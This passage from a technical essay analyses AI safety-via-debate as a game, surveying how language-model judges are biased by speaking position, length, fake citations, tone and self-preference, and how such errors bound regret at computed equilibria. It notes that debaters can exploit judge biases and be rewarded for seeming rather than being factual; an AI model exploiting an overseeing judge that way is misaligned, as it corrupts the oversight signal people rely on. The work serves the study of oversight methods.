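Two careful debaters each get a grade of 8, and either would drop to 7 by turning aggressive, so both being careful is an equilibrium. Both being aggressive is another, because a debater who switched to careful would drop from 5 to 4. Both debaters prefer the first equilibrium, which is odd for a contest.

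Subtracting the opposer's grade from the proposer's makes the game zero-sum. The proposer's payoffs, row by row, become 0, −3, +3 and 0. A debater who turns aggressive against a careful opponent still loses one point, but the opponent loses four, so the debater's net gain is 3. Careful against careful is therefore no longer an equilibrium, which leaves only mutual aggression. In general, subtraction is sure to preserve a debater's comparison between two instructions only if both leave the opponent with the same grade. That will rarely be true in a debate, because much of a debater's work is damaging the other side's case.

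The right payoff table depends on what the debaters want. If they want to win, the difference between their grades is a closer measure of success, but it isn't the same as winning. A debater with margins of +1, +1 and −4 wins two of three debates but averages −0.67. Subtraction also cancels anything the judge adds to both grades, such as a bonus for an interesting motion, but it doesn't cancel independent errors. If each grade has a typical independent error of one point, their difference has a typical error of about 1.4.

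Some researchers deliberately drop the constant sum. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a critic may agree with the proposer's answer, and both can win or both can lose. One version of Bob's prompt also told him to confirm correct solutions, but every vote for Alice still counted against him. Reedi and colleagues ran the same kind of debate as two games. In the competitive game, each prompt was meant to persuade the judge. In the cooperative game, two prompts formed a team that succeeded when the judge chose the correct answer, so their interests were identical.

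### What a verdict can be wrong about

Whether a verdict can be wrong depends on what winning means. If winning means persuading this judge, the verdict is the payoff by definition. A judge's preference for the last speaker is then part of the game, like the advantage of serving in tennis, and a good player should exploit it. The payoff table contains sampling noise but no bias. If the verdict instead stands for something else, such as a human panel's decision or the correct answer, it is a measurement, and the judge's errors can bias every entry in the table.

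Suppose two models debate whether the narrator of a short story dies at the end, and he does. The debater with the correct answer keeps repeating one vague quotation, its opponent quotes three genuine passages that suggest he survived, and the judge picks the opponent. The verdict can't be wrong as a record of who persuaded the judge. If eight out of ten human readers of the transcript also pick the opponent, the verdict matches the panel's majority, though a payoff of 1 overstates the opponent's share of the panel's vote by 0.2. The verdict is false as a claim about the story. Another judge might pick the debater with the correct answer because the story was in its training data. That verdict would be correct about the story but would disagree with the panel's majority, and it would have depended little on the debate.

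Correctness is also awkward to use as a payoff. If the analyst assigns the sides and rewards whichever debater has the true answer, no instruction can change either debater's payoff, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Correctness can work as a payoff if the debater chooses its own answer, as Alice does, or if both debaters gain from a correct verdict, as in Reedi and colleagues' teams. Otherwise, the analyst can measure correctness at the equilibrium without making it part of either debater's payoff.

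Published studies often use the verdict in both ways. Khan and colleagues defined persuasiveness as the judge's approval, so their win rates are correct by definition. They also checked the verdicts against an answer key. Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters on the judge's votes but evaluated the results with an answer checker. Gemp and colleagues treated the judge's payoffs as the definition of the game when they solved their debate games.

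Moniri and colleagues partly defend letting the judge's verdict define who won. They argue that the judge does not bias the game because each pair of models debates every topic twice, with the roles reversed. They concede that a weak judge will reward models for seeming factual rather than being factual, but add that human voters do this too. Reversing the roles cancels a preference for one side of the motion or for one speaking slot, but the judge can still bias the game by preferring one model's prose.

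### Tournaments with a model as judge

Moniri and colleagues ran their tournament with nine models and 25 topics, and a model had to win both debates on a topic to win the topic. When the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 debated each other, the larger model won seven topics, the smaller won none, and the other 18 had no winner. The larger model therefore won 100% of the decided topics, but its average payoff over all 25 would be only 0.28 if a win scores one and a draw scores zero.

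The final ranking was close to that of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. Of the 36 pairs among the nine models, three were in the opposite order, a distance of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three student volunteers also judged 50 debates between the two Llama 2 models. They agreed with GPT-4 on 43, 41 and 38 of them, or 81% overall. That rate is respectable, but the students' judgments cover only one pairing, so they can't show whether GPT-4 was equally reliable on the others.

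Moniri and colleagues then repeated the smaller Llama 2 model's matches with Llama 3 as the judge. The winner changed against one opponent, Mixtral, which had won by five topics to none with GPT-4 as judge but lost by eight to four with Llama 3. Both results stand if winning means persuading the judge, because changing the judge changes the game. But if the verdicts are supposed to measure debating skill, at least one judge has the sign of a payoff entry wrong, unless the reversal is noise, which is possible with so few decided topics.

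Larger tournaments usually leave most of the payoff table empty. Khan and colleagues entered 20 debaters, which makes 190 possible pairings, and played 40 of them. They used a Swiss system, in which each round pairs competitors with similar records. From the results they estimated an Elo rating $E$ for each debater, as chess federations do for players, so that debater 1 beats debater 2 with probability

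$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. An equilibrium solver needs all 190 pairings, and filling in the missing 150 from the ratings assumes that a single number captures each debater's strength against every opponent. That assumption calls for caution, because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) calculated separate ratings for models arguing for and against their own prior views, and the models were more persuasive when they agreed with their side.

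### How often the judges are right

Khan and colleagues (2024) compared model and human judges. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only the debate, in which a program had marked the quotations that came from the story. GPT-4-Turbo chose the correct answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% for models that guessed without a debate. Human judges were correct 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

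Because the order of the answers affected the models' verdicts, Khan and colleagues had them judge every debate twice, with answers A and B swapped. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after the swap and was still over 98% confident. In an earlier test, the debaters' ratings had risen as their arguments got longer, so Khan and colleagues asked for 100 words per argument and rejected drafts under 70 or over 150 words. If too few drafts survived, they cut the long ones short.

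On the same transcripts, the human judges were underconfident and GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. When the human judges took no part in the discussion, they gave verdicts with at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. An analyst could safely treat that confidence as informative, but would have needed to correct a win probability of 0.95 from GPT-4-Turbo before entering it in a payoff table.

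A judge can weigh a transcript perfectly and still be wrong about the story, because the debaters may have quoted the wrong passages. Khan and colleagues read all the debates that human judges got wrong, and in 67% of them the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly. Judges had misread or overlooked something in only 25%. A debate could have more than one cause of error.

The model judges' ratings were also an imperfect guide to what persuades people. They rated one weak debater at 79 and another at −60, yet human judges' results with the two were very similar. Khan and colleagues took this as a sign that people and models find different things persuasive.

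Current models raise a different problem, because they can often answer correctly before the debate starts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself on 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. People and models chose an answer before and after reading a debate. The researchers balanced the human sample so that about half the participants began with a mistaken view of the general topic.

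| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Only the human participants and GPT-5.2 showed a statistically significant change. The models judge the truth far more accurately than the human participants, but they are poor substitutes for them. With two possible answers, a judge that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 58% of the time can agree on at most about two thirds of debates, assuming both see the same mix. Human accuracy also depends on how the verdicts are combined, since pooling them in a confidence-weighted vote gave 65%.

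Payoffs also vary less across the table when the judge can answer correctly without the debate, because the debaters' instructions then have little influence on its verdict. Carro and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be by writing a true or a false general belief into Claude Sonnet 4's prompt. After reading the debates, the model was right 93% of the time with the true belief and 8% of the time with the false one, both within about five percentage points of its accuracy before the debate.

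A model given a human persona may still judge differently from a human. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), model judges with human-like personas were right about COVID-19 claims up to 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. This higher accuracy is a reason to use such models to check facts, but not to predict what people would decide.

Accuracy can also make a lenient judge look better than it is. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 75% accurate, even though it doesn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the correlation between verdicts and correct answers, on which such a judge scores zero. Elasky and colleagues likewise averaged their judges' accuracy on correct answers and on incorrect answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic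 raised this average by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge. False acceptances fell by 7 to 10 points, while false rejections hardly changed. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. Those judges checked the answer much less often once a critic had spoken, and instead summarised its objection.

Formal argumentation theory offers another standard for motions without a correct answer. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) uses QuAD, a method that represents a debate as a network of arguments that attack or support one another. Every argument starts with a score of 0.5. Support raises the score and attacks lower it, with strong attackers counting for more than weak ones. Four models from 2024 received the debates as plain dialogue, without the network, and ranked the arguments by strength.

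With a simple prompt, the average correlation between the models' rankings and QuAD's was 0.11 on a set of online debates. It rose to 0.46 when the prompt included three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. Correlations were lower on longer debates. For the play *Twelve Angry Men*, the best prompt reached 0.43 on an act with 11 arguments but only 0.28 on one with 33. The models ranked individual arguments and never picked a winner, so these low figures don't prove that they were poor judges. QuAD also ignores the content of the arguments. It gives every argument the same starting score of 0.5, so an absurd claim that nobody attacks keeps that score, and a model that sensibly ranks the claim last gets a lower correlation.

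Agreement between several model judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), a study of debating systems that look up their evidence, found that leading models often agreed strongly, partly because models from the same family tend to agree. Their consensus didn't reliably match the competition's official scores. The gap was widest on the maxim of Quality, the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for.

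## Position, length and style: biases as terms in a payoff entry

Many model judges share the same biases. They may favour the side that appears first, the side that writes more, or text that resembles their own. An analyst can measure these preferences separately, so it is useful to give each one its own term in the payoff table. When strategy $i$ meets strategy $j$, the average judged payoff is

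$$\bar J_{ij}=T_{ij}+P_{ij}+L_{ij}+S_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the target payoff, $P_{ij}$ the effect of position, $L_{ij}$ the effect of length, $S_{ij}$ the effect of style and of the writer's identity, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ random noise. The three middle terms are parts of the judge's average error $b(i,j)$. A judge that misreads an argument adds to that error too, but in no pattern that a formula this simple could capture.

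The biases are easier to estimate in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, where 0 means an even chance. Suppose the judge picks the proposer with probability

$$\sigma(q+\beta p+\lambda \ell+\gamma s),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The judge picks the proposer with probability $\sigma(q + \beta p + \lambda \ell + \gamma s)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $q$ is the proposer's real advantage. The variable $p$ is $+1$ if the proposer is in the first position and $-1$ if it is in the second, $\ell$ is how much more the proposer wrote, and $s$ is how much more of the favoured style its text has. The coefficients $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are the judge's position, length and style biases. This is the curve behind Elo ratings with bias terms added, and *OSCAR* (2026) fits a version of it with separate position, length and model-family effects for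 each judge. Biases change the probability most when the two sides are closely matched. An effect of 1 raises a 50% chance of winning to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%.

### Position

The standard test for position bias is to show the judge the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. If the judge picks the answer shown first in both orders, position decided the verdict.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, popularized the test of showing a judge the same two answers in both orders. They generated two similar answers to each question by calling GPT-3.5 twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46%, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 for 24%. Claude-v1 chose the first answer both times in 75% of cases. Changing the assistants' names in the prompt cut that to 11%, so much of its apparent position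 bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". The test was deliberately hard, since even people sometimes couldn't tell the two answers apart.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve more recent models compare 2,205 pairs of chat responses in seven languages on five criteria, including relevance and truthfulness. Human annotators had labelled the same pairs. The position score in the table below is the average, over both orders, of +1 when the judge prefers the first response, −1 when it prefers the second and 0 for a tie. The last column is used in the later discussion of length.

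| Judge | Position score | Same verdict after the swap | Extra preference for the longer response, compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 31.1% | −1.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.19 | 70.9% | +9.9 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.16 | 67.0% | +11.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.01 | 86.8% | +2.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 87.4% | +6.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 68.1% | +2.2 points |
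| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 83.2% | +3.7 points |

The average score over all twelve judges was +0.14. The score is already on the scale of a payoff between −1 and +1, so an average judge would give an extra 0.14 to a player that always appeared first. The whole car debate was worth only 0.1 to the proposer. The stronger models in the table have almost no average bias, but their verdicts can still change when the order is swapped. Qwen3-32B changed about a third of its verdicts, in both directions. Some of those changes may be random, because Mikhailov and colleagues collected only one answer per judge and order.

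Repeating a judge's votes cannot replace swapping the order of the candidates. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro compared edited videos, and three runs in the same order agreed on 83% to 87% of the pairs. Reversing the order changed the win rates greatly. With repeated votes alone, the judge would have looked stable and the standard error would have been small.

The direction and size of position bias depend on the task and the prompt as well as the model, so a figure measured in one setting can't be reused in another. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response in Mikhailov and colleagues' comparisons and again in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where the first response won the majority of its votes on 21 of 29 questions. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), on a dataset of summaries, it favoured the second. The same study estimated a much stronger preference for the second position in Claude Haiku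 4.5, and almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Yet *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reported very little position bias, on average, in three Anthropic judges that included Haiku 4.5.

Dialogue transcripts may well be among the harder cases because they are long. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory verdicts after the two outputs swapped positions on 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset of long outputs. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also reported position and length biases in model judges of multi-turn spoken conversations.

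### What averaging the two orders does

The usual correction is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. This works well, but it understates a real advantage. Suppose the proposer has a real advantage of $q=0.5$ and the judge has a position effect of $\beta=1$. The proposer wins with probability $\sigma(1.5)=0.818$ when it comes first and $\sigma(-0.5)=0.378$ when it comes second. The average is 0.598, while an unbiased judge would have given $\sigma(0.5)=0.622$.

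The average always gives the right winner. Since $\sigma(q-\beta)=1-\sigma(\beta-q)$, the average exceeds one half exactly when $q+\beta>\beta-q$, that is, when $q$ is positive. But the margin is smaller than it would be without the bias. In payoffs of +1 and −1, the proposer's entry falls from 0.245 to 0.195, and with a position effect of 2 it would fall to 0.107. Even after the correction, a strongly biased judge makes good strategies look only slightly better than bad ones. Because the logistic curve is nonlinear, close and lopsided entries shrink by different proportions, so the corrected table is not a scaled-down copy of the true one.

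Zheng and colleagues recommended declaring a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and calling everything else a tie. If a tie scores zero, this gives exactly the same payoff as averaging, because the average of +1 and −1 is zero. Dropping the ties, however, can inflate the win rate. If the two verdicts are independent, the proposer in the example wins in both orders 31% of the time and loses in both 11% of the time, so it wins 73% of the decided contests, well above the true 62%.

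Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities removes the shrinkage. In the example, the average of 1.5 and −0.5 is 0.5, which is the true advantage. This method requires win rates from many debates that are about equally close, and it fails if one side won every debate in one order, because a rate of 100% has infinite log-odds. A regression with a position term is safer when the motions vary. Statisticians have included order effects in such models since the 1970s, and *DIAL* (2026) combines such a model with a limited number of human comparisons to estimate what people prefer.

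Leaving the position term out of the regression can also make a judge look worse than it is, because the shrunken margins resemble those of a judge that responds only weakly to quality. In one dataset analysed in *OSCAR*, Mixtral-8x7B ranked second least sensitive of 20 judges when the regression left out the position term, and 15th when it included the term.

### When the speakers reply to each other

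A program can swap two chat responses because they don't refer to each other, but it can't do this with debate speeches that reply to each other. An opposer's speech that begins by answering the proposer's claim about bus fares makes no sense before that claim has appeared. An analyst can still swap the debaters' names, or the order in which the prompt lists the two answers, as Khan and colleagues did. To change who speaks first, the analyst has to run the debate again, unless both sides wrote their speeches without seeing the other's.

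Rerunning the debates need not add to their number, because an analyst who planned 100 for a pairing can run 50 in each order. This corrects the average payoff in the same way as before. But a difference between the two halves may now reflect the judge's bias towards a position, a real advantage that the position gives the speaker, such as framing the question or having the last word, or both.

Speaking order appears to change the debate itself. *When Order Matters* (2026) had one strong and two weak models discuss questions in turn and then took the majority answer. The strong model had less influence when it spoke last, and the group's answers were less accurate. No judge read those discussions, so a judge's bias can't explain the difference. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent debated in all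 six possible orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, the partisan agent that spoke first pulled everyone's attitudes towards its side in the early rounds. The effect had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks, which suggests that longer debates may be less sensitive to order.

People respond to speaking order too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Over six turns, both sides set out facts, then made their arguments, then gave rebuttals. After exclusions, 369 human judges each read one debate, but not the story, and chose the suspect they believed to be guilty. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time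 when it spoke second, so about 60% chose the first speaker in either case.

That is a large effect, but speaking order may not be the cause. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and no story appeared in both orders. If the first speaker had the stronger case in most of the four, participants would have favoured it whatever the order. Running each story in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from the strength of the case.

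If human readers do favor the first speaker, an analyst who wants to predict their decisions should not remove the first speaker's advantage altogether, because some of it belongs to the target payoff. An even-handed judge would then underrate the first speaker. The position term is the judge's order effect minus the readers' order effect, and measuring it requires human verdicts on debates in both orders. Averaging over both orders is also wrong if the real situation has a fixed order, as a trial does. The table should then contain only debates in that order, and the judge's position bias stays in every entry unless the analyst estimates it separately.

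### Length

Length bias is a judge's preference for longer text at equal quality. Isolating it requires lengthening an answer without improving it. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time.

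A judge that prefers longer answers may be rewarding length itself or completeness. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used two kinds of pairs to separate these explanations. In the expansion pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, while in the truncation pairs, the longer answer was more complete. Three of the five judges clearly favoured the padded answers, but they also chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the truncation pairs, so they responded to both length and quality. Claude slightly favoured the unpadded answers and still chose the complete answer in 96% of the truncation pairs.

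When people also prefer longer answers, the judge's bias is the amount by which its preference exceeds theirs. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, the judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, and the human annotators chose it in 60.2%. This gap of 4.7 points in win rate equals about 0.09 on a payoff scale from −1 to +1. For overall quality, the gap was only 0.2 points when the lengths were within 25% of each other, but 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long as the other.

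Pairs that humans called a tie are especially informative, because quality should have little influence on the judge's choice. When the judge still picked a winner, it picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so some of these pairs may differ in quality in ways that another reader would have noticed. Ties were common, at 43% of the human labels for relevance and 72% for truthfulness, and many pairings of sensible debate instructions may be just as close.

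Other measurements are much more reassuring. In *Reliability without Validity*, the largest length bias among 21 judges on the MT-Bench questions was only 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. The study warns against generalising from this result, because it used one set of instructions and one way of varying length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for length in the cheap ones and none in the frontier models. Analysts often use cheap judges because a payoff table can require thousands of verdicts. A frontier model may well need no length correction, but a short test with padded transcripts is better evidence for this than the model's reputation.

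Length bias is easy to test for in debates. A model can pad one side's speeches without adding or removing a claim, and the opponent's replies still make sense, so there is no need to rerun the debate.

### Caps and regression

Word limits are one way to control length. Khan and colleagues' range of 70 to 150 words still lets one side write twice as much as the other, the ratio at which Mikhailov and colleagues found the large gap. A tighter range removes more of the bias but also changes the game. An instruction to answer every point the opponent makes needs more words than an instruction to repeat one slogan, so a low limit hurts it more.

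Another way is to let the debaters write as much as they like and adjust the results afterwards. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a length-controlled win rate that other researchers introduced in 2024. The analyst fits a regression that predicts the verdicts from quality and length, then recalculates the win rate with the length term set to zero. This made a ranking of chatbots harder to manipulate with padding and brought it closer to human votes.

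Adjusting win rates for length can penalize useful content. Suppose a thorough debater writes 100 words more than a brief one and wins 65% of their debates. If the regression coefficient for 100 extra words is 0.3 in log-odds, the adjusted win rate is 58%. That is the better figure if the extra words were padding, but if they were rebuttals that human readers would have credited, the adjustment has removed seven percentage points that the thorough debater earned. Some researchers argue that longer responses win mainly because they contain more information, and prefer to compare responses of matching length.

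We can't tell from the verdicts alone which explanation is right. If thorough debaters always write about 100 words more than brief ones, the table contains no debate between the two at equal length, and any division of the 65% between quality and length fits the data equally well. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* makes the general point that in comparison data, quality and the judge's preferences about presentation are perfectly confounded unless the analyst adds an assumption or outside evidence. The padding test supplies such evidence because it measures $\lambda$ on text whose content is fixed. Human verdicts on a sample of the debates would be better still, since they show how much readers valued the extra words.

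Length can also affect a judge's accuracy without making it favour anyone. With a simple prompt, the models Sanayei and colleagues tested ranked short arguments more accurately than long ones, and their accuracy also varied with an argument's position in the debate. Worked examples in the prompt reduced both effects. A regression with a single length term would miss this kind of error.

### Authority, tone and jargon

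The car debate had a strategy of appealing to authority, so a judge that gives too much weight to citations would raise the payoffs across that strategy's row of the table. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested for this bias by inserting a fake citation into one of two answers and checking whether the verdict changed. Some verdicts change when the judge simply repeats the comparison, so the result needs a baseline. ChatGPT kept its verdict 91% of the time on a repeat and 66% of the time after a fake citation. For GPT-4o the figures were 93% and 79%, and for GPT-4-Turbo they hardly differed. Fake books and quotations had more influence than fake web links. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less susceptible.

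Emotional language had a larger effect, mostly in the opposite direction. GPT-4o gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time when it judged the same answers again, but only 70% of the time after Ye and colleagues rewrote an answer in an emotional tone. Judges generally preferred the version without emotion, and fearful language did the most harm. This does not necessarily mean that a judge would underrate the emotional strategy in the car debate, because the rewritten answers were solutions to mathematics and science problems, where emotional language is out of place, whereas an appeal to the parents of children hurt by cars is relevant to a debate about banning them.

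Liu and colleagues offer a better design for dialogues. They generated an ordinary debate for each story, then regenerated one side's arguments and rebuttals with jargon, fallacies, extra length or a persistent early framing (anchoring), leaving the other side's turns unchanged. They applied each treatment to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in others, which separates the treatment's effect from the truth of the case. On average, the treatments moved the human participants 8.6 percentage points towards the treated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The separate estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant by itself.

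Those figures are probably higher than ordinary jargon or padding would produce, because Liu and colleagues kept a treated debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the treated side and moved none away. The untreated side also couldn't object to the new wording, whereas a live opponent could have.

The same design would work for a confident tone. A model could turn one side's hedged claims into flat assertions and change nothing else, and the change in the verdicts would estimate the part of $\gamma$ due to tone. Confidence is useful information when a debater is more confident about true claims, so the analyst again needs human verdicts to know how much of the effect to remove.

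Direct corrections for style are weaker than those for position. Ye and colleagues suggest telling the judge to ignore irrelevant features, or screening the text with a separate prompt. In their test of screening, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 both recognised 84% of the fake-authority cases but only about half of the fallacies. Recognising an appeal to authority doesn't show whether the authority is real. When the debaters share a source text, a program that checks their quotations against it is more reliable than any instruction to the judge. Deleting all citations would also remove the bias, but it would penalise a debater that had found good evidence.

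### When the judge also plays

A judge may also favour its own text or a related model's. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher win rate. They considered the evidence inconclusive because the data were limited and both judges also favoured some other models.

The difference between the scores a judge gives its own answers and those it gives other models' answers is a misleading measure of self-preference. A strong model gives its own answers high scores partly because they are good. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave its own answers 5.78 on average and other models' answers 4.92, while the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own almost a point lower than the others'. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for other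 differences.

Better designs hold the answers fixed and vary the judge. Mikhailov and colleagues calculated how much more often each judge preferred a related model's answers than human annotators did, then subtracted the same figure for six judges from unrelated families. If a judge exceeds the humans by 7 points and the unrelated judges exceed them by 2, the family effect is 5 points. The effect was between 5.2 and 11.0 points for nine of the twelve pairs of judge and related writer, and was largest when GPT-5 judged answers by GPT-4. But GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points and disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0, so family membership alone doesn't predict the effect.

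Several other studies use comparable controls. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) counts as self-preference only how much more likely a judge is to pick its own inferior answer than an equally poor answer from a model of similar ability. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges, with a regression to adjust for each judge's strictness and how often each model's responses failed. It found that judges were modestly lenient toward models from their own family. The evidence suggests that many judges do favor their own or their family's answers, but less strongly and less consistently than raw scores imply.

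In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than outside judges ranked them, and hiding the writers' names removed only about 8% of the difference. Judges may favour wording they would have been likely to produce themselves. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests this by recording the probability each judge assigns to the words of each response, then checking how much the family effect changes when the regression includes that probability.

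If the strategies are whole models and one of them is also the judge, the family effect raises that model's payoffs against every unrelated opponent. If the strategies are instructions and the judge's model plays both sides, the effect is the same for both and largely cancels in a verdict. Some of it may remain when an instruction takes the model far from its usual voice, such as by telling it to argue in angry fragments, because that side's text could then be less familiar to the judge than the opponent's.

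The simplest correction is to use a judge from a model family that has no player in the game, or a panel of judges from several families. This removes the family effect but not the biases that families share. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, judges from the same family agreed hardly more often than judges from different families. When one of the five best judges was wrong, another of the five was also wrong 69% of the time, and a majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best single judge. On 8.9% of all comparisons, all five agreed on a verdict that the human annotator had rejected.

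## How judge errors move the computed equilibrium

The judge biases measured above are typically about 0.1 on a payoff scale from −1 to +1. A bias of that size can completely reverse a computed equilibrium or leave the players' strategies unchanged, depending on which payoff entries the judge gets wrong and in which direction. Even after a complete reversal, a player can lose only a limited amount by following the judge's equilibrium.

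### A limit on regret

If every judged payoff lies within $\epsilon$ of its target payoff, then at any Nash equilibrium of the judged table, no player can gain more than $2\epsilon$ in target payoff by deviating alone.

To prove this, write $u_i$ for player $i$'s target payoff and $\hat u_i$ for its judged payoff, and let $\sigma$ be an equilibrium of the judged table. The payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of entries, so it is also off by at most $\epsilon$. For any alternative strategy $s_i'$,

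$$u_i(s_i',\sigma_{-i})\;\le\;\hat u_i(s_i',\sigma_{-i})+\epsilon\;\le\;\hat u_i(\sigma)+\epsilon\;\le\;u_i(\sigma)+2\epsilon.$$

The first and last steps switch between true and judged payoffs, each introducing an error of at most $\epsilon$. The middle step holds because $\sigma$ is an equilibrium of the judged table. In the worst case, the judge overrates the player's current strategy by $\epsilon$ and underrates the best alternative by $\epsilon$.

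Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, proved this for empirical games in general. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, proved it in both directions. Every equilibrium of the target game has a regret of at most $2\epsilon$ in the judged game, and every profile with a judged regret of at most $2\epsilon$ has a target regret of at most $4\epsilon$. An analyst who lists all profiles with a judged regret of at most $2\epsilon$ will therefore include every target equilibrium, though the list may be too long to be useful.

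In a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv is at most $2\epsilon$, as Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*. NashConv adds the two players' regrets, but the limit doesn't double to $4\epsilon$ because the payoff of the strategies in use appears in both regrets with opposite signs and cancels. In the car debate, the judge and the panel of readers disagreed by 0.4 on one entry, so NashConv on the panel's table could have been as high as 0.8, but it was only 0.2.

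### Noise shrinks and bias does not

Part of $\epsilon$ is sampling noise. The formula that gave 1,178 debates per pairing for the car debate uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average is to be far from its long-run value, and adds up the nine entries' probabilities of failure. Tuyls and colleagues multiply the nine probabilities of success instead, which lowers the number slightly to 1,173. However, the sample-size formula printed in their paper omits a factor of two inside the logarithm and would give only 1,035.

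Studies often fall well short of such numbers. Tuyls and colleagues analysed three versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, using 63 to 133 games per pairing. They could guarantee with a probability of only 0.78 that all the win rates were within 0.15 of their true values, an error bound that limits regret to 0.30. The rules of Go determine the winner, so the small number of games was the only source of error.

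A language-model judge also introduces bias. The usual guarantees assume that simulated runs return the correct payoff on average. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2022) state this assumption explicitly in *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. Their simulator's payoffs scatter around the true payoff of whatever ending the players reach, so the average over many runs is an unbiased estimate. They also found that recording part of the game tree gives more accurate estimates from the same number of runs. A judge that adds 0.1 for length breaks the assumption, and the estimates then converge on the judged payoff instead of the true one, whether or not part of the tree is recorded.

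If noise is at most $\eta$ and bias at most $\beta$, each player's regret is at most $2(\eta+\beta)$. The following figures apply Hoeffding's inequality to the nine payoffs of the car debate, with 95% confidence.

| Debates per pairing | Largest noise | Limit on regret with no bias | Limit on regret with a bias of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 1,178 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
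| 4,712 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 117,800 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Running 117,800 debates instead of 1,178 costs a hundred times as much but, with the bias present, reduces the limit by less than half. Long before that point, an analyst would learn more by checking the judge. The 95% confidence in a published guarantee also accounts only for noise, so it applies to the game as the judge scores it.

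### Which errors change anyone's choice

As with GPT-4's ratings of social encounters, a constant added to all of a player's payoffs changes none of its choices. The same is true of some errors that aren't constant. To see which, suppose that the judged payoff of player $i$ is

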